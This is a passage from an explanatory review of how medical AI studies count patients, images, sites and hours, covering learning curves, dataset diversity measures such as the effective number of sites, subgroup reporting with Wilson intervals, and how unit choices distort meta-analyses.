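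Karasikov and colleagues argue that if a model trained on 12,000 slides can perform this well, current training methods must be getting too little out of very large collections. They do not conclude that small datasets are enough. Their results fit their explanation, but also the simpler one that the extra slides contain little new information.

### Learning curves by patient

A learning curve shows how performance changes as a training set grows. Klimont, Oronowicz-Jaśkowiak and colleagues (2020) plotted one in *Deep learning for cerebral angiography segmentation from non-contrast computed tomography*, measuring training set size in patients. Their model outlines the brain's arteries on CT scans taken without the injected dye that normally makes arteries visible. They trained it on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 patients and tested each version on 12 others. They repeated this with five separate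 test groups, drawing the training patients five times for each group.

The largest gain came between 20 and 40 patients, with little difference between 80 and 100. The researchers concluded that more patients would not help this network much. That is probably right for patients like theirs, who were all scanned on the same machine. But performance can level off because the model has learned everything common in the data, while rare cases remain hard. In a final test on 11 patients, the worst result was for a patient with an unusually large bulge in an artery and a wider scan than the others. Leaving out that patient raised the average overlap with the correct outline from 0.638 to 0.655 (1 would be perfect).

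Each added patient also brought a full set of slices, so this design cannot separate the effect of adding patients from the effect of adding images. The same problem arises when developers train on different fractions of a collection. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* found that a brain-scan model kept improving with more of its training data, but by less each time.

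### More people or more data from each person

To separate the effect of the number of people from that of the amount of data, researchers have to compare datasets of many people with a little data each against those of fewer people with a lot. Most studies that do this use wearable sensors or brain recordings, where the unit of data is an hour of signal instead of an image.

Wearable datasets can also rank differently by hours than by people. *OpenMHC* (2026) released over 67 million hours of wearable data from 11,894 people. The developers compare it with LSM-2, an earlier model trained on about 40 million hours from 60,440 people. OpenMHC has about 1.7 times as many hours from about a fifth as many people. Its total also includes time when the device recorded nothing, because the developers count 24 hours for each day of data.

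Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, trained models on smartwatch data from 165,090 people to fill in hidden parts of the signal. When they kept the total number of hours the same, using fewer people with more hours each gave similar results. They suggest that the variety of activities in a person's day may explain this, and still recommend adding both people and hours. Each person in their main dataset contributed only 50 hours, in ten five-hour windows, so the comparison shows that more hours from the same person are useful up to that point, but not whether they would still be useful after thousands of hours.

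Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition*, reached the opposite conclusion with phone data from 60 people. They enlarged the training data either by adding users or by adding more recordings from every user. In both cases the error followed a power law, so it fell by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the data. In one of their five splits, the error was proportional to D^−0.049 when they added users and to D^−0.017 when they added recordings, where D is the number of hours of data. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by 3.3% with new users and by 1.2% with more recordings from the same users.

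These percentages are small, but the error measures how well the model fills in hidden signal, and small changes in it can correspond to larger changes in performance on a useful task. The curves also show that, at 300 hours, the error was about 5% lower when the data came from all the training users than when it came from about 11 of them.

Hoddes and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different signals and tests. Their model learned from the raw motion signal, while the smartwatch model learned from minute-by-minute summaries. The number of people may also matter, because a 61st person probably adds more variety than a 100,001st. A study that starts with over 100,000 people can therefore lose many of them without much effect.

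*Inertia-1* (2026), which trained on motion data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, found that adding people and adding segments per person each improved its predictions of disease in people who were not in the training data. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) also found continuing gains from more data, most consistently when the developers enlarged the network too.

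**Brain recordings.** Studies of brain signals disagree in a similar way, partly because they test on different people. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), researchers tried to identify the picture a person was looking at. More recordings improved the results with no sign of a limit, but more people gave no clear benefit for EEG. The researchers trained and tested on the same people, so adding a person could improve the results only if their brain responses resembled those of the others.

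The largest group in that study had 48 people, which may have been too few to show an effect. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) matched EEG recordings to the videos people were watching and found a steady gain each time the number of people doubled. With fewer than about 50 people, however, the gain was too small to detect. According to *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026), Bomatter and Gouk also found that additional participants improved EEG models more than longer recordings did.

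Scan length plays a larger role in functional MRI. *Comparing and Scaling fMRI Features for Brain-Behavior Prediction* (2025) varied the number of people and the number of scanning sessions in models that predict a person's age, sex and cognitive ability. The best predictions required the maximum of both. With short scans, adding people eventually stopped improving predictions of sex and cognitive ability, presumably because a short recording of one brain is too noisy to learn much from. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) also considers cost. Recruiting each new participant costs money, so a longer scan can be better value even when a new person would add more information per hour.

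Extra CT slices or image tiles from the same person probably help less than extra hours of these recordings. Another hour of smartwatch data can capture a new activity, and a longer brain scan averages out noise, but a neighbouring CT slice or an overlapping tile does much less of either. Scans of the same patient taken years apart could be an exception.

### Data from unfamiliar sources

Aben and colleagues found that scores on the TP53 test, which uses TCGA images like those in training, kept rising with more slides and more tiles. Scores on the four tests from other sources mostly levelled off early. The researchers conclude that more samples of the same kind help mainly on data similar to the training images, and that doing better on other data takes images from other hospitals, tissues and cancers.

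The first half of that conclusion has direct support, but the pattern could have another cause. TP53 was also the hardest test, so it had the most room to improve. Its best score in this experiment was 62%, where guessing gives 50%, while the CRC scores were already near 93% with 1,000 tiles. A familiar test that was easy, or an unfamiliar one that was hard, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

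The second half is a prediction, because the experiment never added images from anywhere else. Karasikov and colleagues came closer to testing it by training a mid-sized network on different combinations of four collections. The network scored 0.753 on a group of 12 tests with TCGA alone and 0.768 with all four collections. The four-collection score fell to 0.742 without TCGA's 12,000 slides, which come from many hospitals and 32 types of cancer, but only to 0.765 without GTEx's 25,000 slides, which come from only 838 donors.

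This fits the idea that slides from a few people add less than you would expect from the number of slides. But the collections also differ in the diseases and tissues they cover, so the number of donors may not be the reason. And adding the 80,000 slides from 10,141 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to TCGA raised the score by only 0.006, even though the patients and the hospital were new to the model.

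NeuroFM is the clearest case in which the right kind of data mattered more than the amount. It outperformed UNI, UNI2, Virchow, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath across 60 brain disease tests, although Virchow2 was trained on more slides and tiles. Verma and colleagues kept the test patients out of the training data, but some of the tests use slides from Columbia University, which also supplied training slides. Part of NeuroFM's advantage may therefore come from training on slides from the same hospital, as well as from training on brain tissue.

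The sensor studies also leave open whether more data helps with unfamiliar sources. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) points out that studies showing steady gains from more data have mostly used the same hardware worn on the same part of the body. Differences between devices could grow with the size of the collection instead of averaging out, and adding data from a single model of watch would not show which happens.

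## Why counts do not measure diversity

A dataset can be diverse in its sites, equipment, diseases or time span without being diverse in its people (their age, sex, ethnicity and skin tone), and vice versa. For example, a hospital in one city may own scanners from five manufacturers, and a collection from ten countries may include almost no children.

A patient count limits how many kinds of people a dataset can include. *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of models that combine ultrasound with text. One of the models, PlaqueCap, describes deposits in heart arteries and uses 2,175 images of ten people. Including one man and one woman from each of six age groups would take twelve people.

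A large collection avoids that limit, but its size does not show how diverse its patients are. The ISIC archive has over 80,000 close-up images of skin lesions. Dermatologists grade skin by how it reacts to sunlight, using the Fitzpatrick scale from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, most ISIC images show types I to III from European and Australian patients, and very few show types V and VI. *MST-AI*, a study that estimates skin colour in these images, argues that they represent patients broadly because they come from several institutions over several years, but images from many places and years can still include few patients with dark skin.

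The same review describes a possible consequence. Mitre and colleagues set an AI system to catch 95% of cancers and tested it on harmless marks on the palms, soles and nails of Black patients. It correctly cleared between 0% and 4.3% of the marks and flagged the rest as suspicious.

Equipment can affect results too. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a lung nodule detection system that found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. It raised between 1.3 and 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the scanner manufacturer. Disease mix also differs between datasets and clinics. Melanoma makes up 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess, but 30–50% of most test sets in the dermatology review.

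### The effective number of sites

Suppose a study has 10,000 patients from five hospitals, with 9,600 from one hospital and 100 from each of the others. The paper can truthfully report five sites, but its data come almost entirely from one. The effective number of sites shows this:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

The effective number of hospitals is 1/Σp², where p is each hospital's share of the patients and Σ means adding up over all hospitals. If one hospital supplies 96% of the patients and four others supply 1% each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.9216 + 0.0004 = 0.922, and the effective number is about 1.1. If each hospital instead supplied 2,000 of the 10,000 patients, the sum would be 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the effective number would be 5. The sum is also the probability that two patients drawn at random come from the same hospital, which is 92% for the uneven split and 20% for the even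 one.

Some real datasets are split this unevenly. The ultrasound review includes VLS, a model that drafts reports on eye scans. Its data come from 9,670 patients at three hospitals. Two of the hospitals supplied 269 and 70 patients, so the third supplied about 9,300, and the effective number of hospitals is 1.1. The developers used the two small groups only for testing, which is a good use for them, but describing the whole collection as coming from three hospitals is misleading.

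The effective number has two weaknesses. It ignores total size, so 100,000 patients split in the same proportions would still score 1.1. Each small hospital would then supply 1,000 patients, perhaps enough to analyse separately. It also treats all sites as equally different, so five neighbouring hospitals with the same scanners and similar patients can score 5, the same as five hospitals on five continents.

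### Many sites in the data, few in the test

Data from many centres can help a model learn, but they show how well it works in a new hospital only if developers keep some centres out of training. Vergara-Richart and colleagues reviewed 67 radiology studies and found that 56 used data from several centres and seven used a single centre. The other four gave no number or had no training data of their own. Only 23 of the 67 tested performance across centres, and four tested it across scanners. The reviewers count 97% of the studies as having tested generalisation in some form, but most often this meant testing on a different disease, which does not show whether a model works in a different hospital.

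The number of centres is also a poor guide to the variety of equipment. Three of the seven single-centre studies each used images from 14 scanners, and in one study the scanners came from five manufacturers. Two of the three probably used the same image collection, so there may be only two separate examples. Even so, a single large hospital can have more types of scanner than several small ones together.

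Tang and colleagues recorded where each study's development data came from and whether the study also tested its model on data from a separate source, but they did not give datasets a diversity score. They counted a test group as independent only if its patients were new to the model, the developers had not used it to choose or adjust the model, and it came from another institution, healthcare system or held-out dataset. The table shows some of the studies they compared.

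| Model | Data for development | Separate test source |
|---|---|---|
| EchoPrime (heart) | 108,913 patients, one healthcare system | Four other healthcare systems |
| SonoEye (eye) | 70,452 patients, one site | Two sites, 511 and 1,666 patients |
| FTC-Net (thyroid) | 1,462 patients, 14 institutions | Two groups, 578 and 381 patients |
| Pregnancy scan model | 273 examinations, plus public data | 29 examinations at a second institution |
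| Grounding DINO-US-SAM (several organs) | 15 public datasets | Three other public datasets, 2,808 images |
| AbVLM-Q (abdomen) | 7,766 scans, two hospitals | None |
| VisualGLM EUS (ultrasound from inside the gut) | 519 cases, five centres | None |

AbVLM-Q and VisualGLM EUS pooled the data from all their centres and then split it at random. Every centre therefore probably supplied both training and test cases, so the scores don't measure how well the models work at new hospitals. SonoEye used data from one site for development, but its tests at two others are better evidence that it works elsewhere.

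In the ultrasound studies, the largest number in a paper is also a poor measure of diversity. EchoPrime trained on 12.1 million videos, or about 111 per patient, all from one healthcare system. FTC-Net has 6,477 images of 2,421 patients from 14 institutions. A healthcare system can include several hospitals, so one system and 14 institutions are not directly comparable, but FTC-Net probably covers a wider range of places than its size suggests.

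The table cannot show which model is best, and Tang and colleagues do not use it that way. It also depends on what the studies disclosed, and in 18 of the 32, the reviewers could not tell whether the developers had kept each patient or examination in only one part of the data.

### Scores that try to measure diversity

Researchers have also developed formulas that score the diversity of a whole dataset, mostly to check whether image generators produce varied pictures. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores help in choosing training data for medical AI. They used front-view chest X-rays from PadChest, taken at one hospital with two makes of scanner.

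They trained models to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on five versions of the data: all images, women only, men only, and each scanner make alone. They tested every model on the same held-out fifth of the images, keeping each patient on one side of the split. They also scored each training set with several metrics:

- **Inception Score.** A network built to recognise objects in ordinary photographs assigns each image to a category. The score is high when it is confident about each image and the images spread evenly over many categories.
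- **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).** The same network turns images into lists of numbers, and the FID measures how far the average and spread of those numbers are from a reference set. A lower value means a closer match. The reference here was the test set.
- **Vendi Score.** This is based on a measure that ecologists use to count species. A program calculates how alike every pair of images is, and the score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of image. It is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if none are alike. The researchers calculated it in three ways: from raw pixels, from the directions of edges in the image and from the network's numbers.
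- **Text and metadata similarity.** Two scores measure how alike the radiologists' reports are, one by shared wording and one by meaning. Another measures how alike the patients and images are in age, sex, camera angle and scanner.

The Vendi Score works much like the effective number of sites, 1/Σp². If two patients count as identical when they share a hospital and completely different when they do not, the Vendi Score for the five-hospital example is 1.25 instead of 1.1, because it gives the small hospitals slightly more weight.

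| Training data | Images | Showing pneumothorax | FID (lower is closer to the test set) | Vendi Score from network (higher is more varied) | Metadata similarity (lower is more varied) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 86,460 | 306 | 0.57 | 5.24 | 0.69 | 0.796 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 2.81 | 5.19 | 0.76 | 0.762 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanners only | 43,047 | 270 | 9.82 | 6.07 | 0.80 | 0.652 |
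| Imaging Dynamics scanners only | 43,413 | 36 | 13.17 | 3.96 | 0.85 | 0.546 |

The full set was the most diverse by FID and metadata similarity, but the Philips images alone were the most diverse by the network-based Vendi Score and the Inception Score, so removing half the data appeared to increase diversity on those two metrics. The three versions of the Vendi Score agreed fairly well on X-rays but poorly on a second dataset of altered handwritten digits, so the result can depend heavily on how the program defines similarity.

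Sourget and colleagues also compared each metric's ranking of the five training sets with the models' ranking by AUROC. The rank correlation was at most 0.4 for the image and metadata scores other than FID. For FID, the published values give 0.7. Similarity in the meaning of the reports had the highest correlation, 0.8, but its score rounds to 0.52 for all five sets. With only five sets, a random order would reach 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. The study therefore cannot establish that any of these metrics predicts performance.

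Even the result for FID may reflect scanner differences more than diversity. Philips scanners produced half of the training images but 88% of those showing pneumothorax, so the effective number of scanner makes is 2.0 for all images and 1.3 for images with the disease. A model can use scanner make to predict pneumothorax, since Imaging Dynamics images rarely show it, without learning anything about lungs.

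The model trained on all images seems to have relied partly on recognising the scanner. Its AUROC was 0.796 on the whole test set but only 0.636 on the Philips images and 0.525 on the Imaging Dynamics images. A model with those two scores that also rated every Philips image as more suspicious than every Imaging Dynamics image would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80. Most of its advantage over the single-scanner models may therefore come from recognising the scanner. This raised its test score because the test set had the same imbalance as the training data, but it would not help at a hospital with different scanners.

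The model trained only on Philips images scored 0.666 on the Imaging Dynamics images, while the model trained on both scored 0.525. This suggests that adding training images from a second scanner can make a model worse on images from that scanner, but the comparison includes only three test images with pneumothorax.

The researchers also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process images differently, and did not mention patient demographics until asked. According to the resident, trainees learn that some diseases are more common in men or women, but not that those diseases look different on men's and women's X-rays. The resident thought a range of disease severity matters less for chest X-rays than for CT, since X-rays often miss small findings such as tumours under 2 cm.

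FID fits this opinion best, since it changed much more between scanners than between the sexes. But this is one doctor's opinion about one type of image. It also concerns what a doctor can see, and AI can pick up features that doctors cannot. For example, other researchers have found that models can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do.

### Where competition data come from

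*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* shows how geographically narrow widely used datasets can be. It covers 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, of which 70% used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. Only 1.3% used data from South America and 1.0% from Africa. North America's share of tasks was 15.9 times its share of the world's population, Europe's was 7.9 times, and Africa's was about a tenth.

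Training set size varied just as widely, with a median of 17 cases for tasks with data from Japan and 22,601 for tasks with data from Italy. In a country's share of tasks, a task with 17 cases counts as much as one with thousands. The audit therefore shows how often competitions use data from each country, but not what share of the patients live there.

The typical competition task used data from one centre and two devices. The average was six centres because a few tasks used many more, including one that used 500. Readers who see only the average would think most tasks used data from several centres.

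The competitions also favour some kinds of scan. MRI accounts for 35% of the tasks, 4.4 times its share of medical imaging in the United States, while ultrasound's share of the tasks is about a sixth of its share of imaging. The competitions therefore provide little evidence about how well models handle the scans that patients have most often.

### Who is in the data

Researchers can check whether a model works equally well for different groups only if they know which groups the patients belong to. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of US studies, found that several systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups.

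Many datasets lack demographic information. According to *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, only four of 23 public chest X-ray datasets (17%) reported race or ethnicity. Of the open eye datasets described earlier, 74% gave no information on age, sex or ethnicity. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of AI studies in highly cited eye journals reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

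Broad labels can also hide differences within a group. RSNA describes an analysis of how often a model missed disease. The gaps between smaller groups within one racial category, such as Korean and Indian patients within "Asian", were often larger than the gaps between the broad categories. A dataset can therefore include each patient's race and still not show which patients' disease a model is missing.

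*Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* found that three of 54 skin datasets report Fitzpatrick skin type, while 35% report age. Ethnicity is not a good substitute for skin type, because people of one ethnicity can have very different skin tones. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a later review of reviews, found skin tone labels in three of 35 datasets. Over 70% of the contributors to those 35 datasets were from North America, Europe or Oceania.

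A dataset with skin-type labels can still be unbalanced. Of the three labelled datasets in the first review, Fitzpatrick 17k has 635 images of type VI skin among 16,577, and PAD-UFES-20 has one among the 1,494 images with a skin type. One image is not enough to estimate a model's accuracy on type VI skin, however many other images the dataset includes.

Studies of AI products on the market also often describe their patients by group without reporting results for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) collected 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on outside patients. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age group or race, but only 83 gave the product's results for any such group, and only 77 (14% of the 545) also stated how many patients were in the groups.

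Missing patient counts were most common in results by age. Sixty-seven studies gave results by age group, but 27 of them did not state the number of patients in each group, so a reader cannot judge how much weight to give the results. Race was the least reported, with eight studies giving both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity.

The odds that a study reported subgroup results rose by about 4% a year, but the data are also consistent with no change. Manufacturer-funded studies were no more or less likely than others to report them.

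### How bad a hidden result can be

An overall score can conceal a very poor result for a small group. The extreme case is a model that makes all its mistakes in one group, and Walston and colleagues give a formula for it:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Here S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients. Strictly, x should be the group's share of patients who have the disease, since sensitivity is measured only in them. If the result is negative, the lowest possible sensitivity is 0%.

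Lunit Insight CXR, the most studied product in the review, had an average reported sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If every missed case were a woman, the sensitivity for women would be 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47). For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the typical share of Asian patients in the reviewed datasets, sensitivity could be 0%.

In the five-hospital example, the four small hospitals together have 4% of the patients. If the disease is equally common everywhere, a model could miss every case at all four and still detect 90% of all cases by detecting 94% of those at the large one. The overall score alone cannot rule out such uneven performance, though the example is not evidence that any real product performs this way.

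### How many patients a subgroup needs

Reporting a subgroup's result is useful only if the subgroup is large enough. The usual tool for a percentage based on few people is the Wilson interval. If a model finds a share p of n patients who have the disease, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Suppose a test includes 30 women with the disease and the model finds 27 of them, so p is 0.9 and z²/n is 0.128. The top line is 0.964 ± 0.125, and dividing by 1.128 gives 0.855 ± 0.111, an interval from 74% to 97%. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 79% to 101%, but the model can't find more than 100% of the women with the disease.

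| People with the disease | Sensitivity found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 140 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| 960 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

If 10% of the patients in the five-hospital example have the disease, a small hospital has ten cases and the large one has 960. With so few cases, a sensitivity of 90% at a small hospital could come from anything from a poor model to an excellent one.

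In all of these calculations, n is the number of people, not images. If the 30 women had 20 images each, treating the 600 images as independent would give an interval of 87% to 92%. If images of the same woman had a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 600 images would carry about as much information as 57 independent images, and the interval would be 80% to 95%.

Comparing two groups takes more patients than describing one. Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a study of tuberculosis software would need to compare men with women. They call their method the Wilson equation, but it is the standard sample-size formula for comparing two percentages:

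n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here the overall sensitivity p is 90%, and the sensitivities in the two groups are p₁ = 95% and p₂ = 85%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists. The numerator is (0.832 + 0.351)², or about 1.40, and dividing by 0.01 gives 140 people with tuberculosis of each sex. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women.

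By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets (67%) were probably too small for an analysis by sex. A gap of ten percentage points is large, so most of these datasets could easily miss a difference that doctors would care about. The datasets may still be large enough to estimate overall performance, which was their original purpose.

The total number of patients was a poor guide to which datasets were large enough. A dataset of 929 patients met the requirement because just over half had tuberculosis, while one of 5,887 patients fell far short because only about 16 did.

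## Comparing and pooling studies that count differently

A reviewer who wants to know how well AI detects a disease usually starts with a table listing each study and its size. The reviewer may then run a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Both steps need sizes in the same unit, which many studies don't report.

### Filling in the size column

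*Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* covers 28 studies of software that looks for damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, on MRI. Six studies did not report the number of participants, and eleven did not report what share of participants had the disease. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so the missing shares matter as much as the missing totals. The shares in the other 17 studies ranged over 87 percentage points, so a reviewer cannot guess a missing share from the total number of participants.

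The reviewers also listed the number of images in each training set, but the entries can't all be in the same unit. The median is 583 images, close to the median of 530.5 participants. A knee MRI has dozens of slices, so many of these "images" must be whole examinations. For one study, they list 114.8 training images and 49.2 validation images, apparently calculated as 70% and 30% of 164.

When a study leaves out needed data, the simplest response is to drop it. The knee reviewers emailed researchers whose reports were incomplete, but still had enough data to pool only 15 of the 28 studies. They dropped five of the six studies that gave no participant number and eight of the other 22. Studies that omit the number of people apparently tend to omit other results too, so the pooled studies are not a random sample. Three of the dropped studies reported AUROCs of 0.9 or more for at least some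 of their models, while the pooled figure for models tested on in-house data was 0.86. Dropping them may have lowered the average, although high scores in poorly reported studies may be the least reliable.

*Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery* dropped three studies from its participant figures only. These were the three that counted lymph nodes, images and "patient sides" instead of people. Dropping the study with 28,080 images was sensible, because if the other 34 studies averaged 150 patients, counting each image as a patient would raise the mean to about 950. Of the other two studies, one had a usable count of 129 patients and the other had at most 139. Including both could only have lowered the reported median of 150 or left it unchanged, so omitting them made the typical study look slightly larger, if anything.

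The review kept all three studies in its table of performance results. The one with 644 images had split them 80:20 by image, which allows data leakage. With an average of five images per patient, a random split would leave about 99.8% of test images with another image from the same patient in the training set. The table still lists this study's score alongside scores from studies that split their data by patient.

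Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, made a similar choice on a larger scale. Of their 264 studies, 46 (17%) gave only the number of recordings, images or signals. They did not contact the researchers, but kept the 46 studies in their summary of accuracy and left them out of every analysis of sample size. They had already excluded 13 reports that gave neither a usable participant count nor the method of diagnosis.

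A reviewer can also use a lower bound on the number of patients. The rectal study with 139 patient sides must include at least 70 people, since nobody has more than two sides. But the true number could be as high as 139, in which case a meta-analysis that used 70 would give the study too little weight. The lower bound doesn't help when a study reports only that it used 2,000 images, because they could all come from one person.

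Converting image counts to patient counts with a typical ratio is worse. *What Are Computer‐Assisted Methods Achieving in Fine‐Needle Aspiration Cytology of the Pancreas?* (Mirzan and Dina, 2026) reviews software that examines cells drawn from the pancreas with a needle. Eleven of its studies give both patients (or cases) and images, with a median of about 20 images per patient. The table shows the patient counts a reviewer would estimate for five of them by dividing the image count by 20.

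| Study | Images | Actual patients or cases | Patients estimated from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azzouz | 21,652 | 72 | 1,083 |
| Zhang (2022) | 5,345 | 194 | 267 |
| Fujii | 4,159 | 45 | 208 |
| Momeni-Boroujeni | 277 | 75 | 14 |
| Khozeymeh | 150 | 115 | 8 |

The estimates range from 15 times too high to 15 times too low. The study with the largest estimate is actually one of the smaller ones.

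Accuracy per image cannot be converted to accuracy per patient either. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* describes a test for an eye disease of premature babies that used smartphone video. Its sensitivity was 76.7% per frame and 93.3% per patient, but its specificity per patient was 55.2%. Studies also use different rules for combining frames or images. In one of the pancreas studies, a patient's sample counted as malignant only if three images were positive.

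Mixing counts of people and images can also distort the ratio of sick to healthy cases. *Can artificial intelligence with multimodal imaging outperform traditional methods*, a review of AI for an age-related eye disease, calculated this ratio from "subjects or images", depending on the study. If a study photographs 20 people with the disease ten times each and 100 healthy people once each, the ratio is 0.2 when counting people and 2 when counting images.

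Of these options, only writing to the researchers can recover the true number, but it often fails. In another meniscus review, *Artificial intelligence applied to magnetic resonance imaging*, the reviewers gained one usable study by contacting researchers but could not get full data for three others, including the only two in the review with no patient number. Researchers who reply probably have better records than those who don't, so this method has a selection bias too. If a dataset's patient identifiers were removed before release, the researchers who used it may not know how many patients it includes.

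*Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging* avoids mixing units by keeping a separate column for each. The medians were 179 patients, 888 images, 1,152 nodules and 27,029 slices, each calculated only from the studies that reported that unit.

Software can now search papers for participant numbers, but it makes its own errors. Pinto Neto and Pinho used automatically extracted counts to rate whether each study had enough participants. They then reread 71 studies in which a single wrong input would change the rating, and changed 29 of the ratings, 27 of them to a stricter one.

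### What size does to a pooled result

Suppose two studies test a model only on people who have the disease. Study A has 200 patients with one image each, and the model finds the disease in 80% of the images. Study B has 50 patients with 40 images each, and the model finds it in 95%. The simplest pooled sensitivity is an average weighted by size:

pooled sensitivity = (n_A × 0.80 + n_B × 0.95) / (n_A + n_B)

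The answer depends on what n counts. Study B has 2,000 images, but at ρ = 0.5 its design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so its effective sample size is about 98.

| Weighted by | Study A | Study B | Pooled sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 2,000 | 94% |
| Patients | 200 | 50 | 83% |
| Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 | 200 | 98 | 85% |

Weighting the studies by image count gives 91% of the weight to the study with a fifth of the patients. The model then appears to miss about one case in 16, compared with one in six when the studies are weighted by patients. If study B had not reported its 50 patients, a reviewer could calculate only the image-weighted figure in the first row.

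Most meta-analyses use a more elaborate method. A fixed-effect analysis weights each study by the inverse of its variance. If B's images are treated as independent, B gets 97% of the weight and the pooled sensitivity is 95%. A random-effects analysis, which the knee reviewers used, assumes that the true sensitivity differs between studies and adds an estimate of that variation to each study's own variance. In this example, the variation between studies is so large that A and B get almost equal weights, and the pooled sensitivity is about 88% whether B counts as 2,000 images or 98.

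Random effects therefore limit the distortion of the average, but they give a study of 50 people as much influence as one of 200. Counting images can also make chance variation look like real disagreement between studies. Suppose B's sensitivity were 86%, six points above A's. Reviewers often report I², the estimated share of variation between results that chance does not explain. I² would be 76% if B were counted as 2,000 independent images, but 44% with an effective sample size of 98. The difference between A and B would be statistically significant only with the image count.

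Some reviews count the same patients more than once even after choosing a unit. The knee reviewers took 92 results tables from 15 studies and used 70 of them, from 12 studies, in their main estimate for AI. Five studies had separate tables for the inner and outer meniscus of the same knees. The reviewers describe no adjustment for tables that share patients, so a study that tested more models or reported more subdivisions had more influence on the estimate. They also did not sort the tables by unit of analysis.

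Other reviewers have made a modest improvement by sorting studies by unit. Mirzan and Dina separately pooled five studies that scored single images and five that scored whole patients. Sensitivity was 91% for images (95% interval 86% to 94%) and 85% for patients (69% to 93%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups of studies also used different software and different patients, so the difference does not measure the effect of the unit alone.

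*Application of Radiomics in Melanoma*, a review of models that use numerical features of scans, reported a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for six studies of patients and 0.74 for four studies of individual lesions. Combining all ten gave 0.83, which describes neither group. *Artificial intelligence for lung cancer classification in cytology specimens* pooled results on cells, image patches, whole slides and specimens, though its reviewers caution that these are not interchangeable.

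With both counts available, a reviewer can check how much repetition matters. *Contrast-enhanced ultrasound versus CT angiography for endoleak detection after EVAR* compares two ways to find blood leaking around an implant in the aorta. The review is not about AI, but its method would transfer easily. The reviewers divided the number of examinations by the number of participants and flagged seven studies, mostly because this ratio was above 1.10. Those seven supplied 968 of the 2,452 examinations (39.5%). The reviewers planned in advance to repeat the analysis on the other 11 studies.

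That check cannot correct the flagged studies. Correcting them would take patient-level data or margins of error that already account for repeated images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* makes this point about studies that count several teeth or tooth surfaces per person, and warns that without such data, standard meta-analysis can overstate the precision of its results.

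A few studies report the details reviewers need. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* tested software for detecting a severe sign of eye disease in premature infants. It used 98 images from eight infants, only three of whom had the sign. The AUROC was 0.929 with images weighted equally and 0.905 with infants weighted equally. Resampling whole infants gave a 95% interval of 0.752 to 0.999. A reviewer who recorded only "98 images, AUROC 0.929" would miss that the images came from just eight infants.

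### Whether larger studies report lower accuracy

*Cross-validation failure* (2017) combined the results of several reviews and found that smaller studies typically reported higher accuracy, even though a model should do better with more training data.

Chance and selective publication can produce this pattern. Suppose many teams build models that are right for 70% of people. A team that tests on 20 people will score 85% or more about one time in nine by luck, while a team that tests on 200 almost never will. If high scores are more likely to be published, the published small studies will look better than the large ones. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) names overfitting as another cause, which is also worse in small samples.

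*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) tested the effect of sample size by drawing samples of different sizes from a single dataset. Small test sets accounted for the overoptimistic results more than small training sets did.

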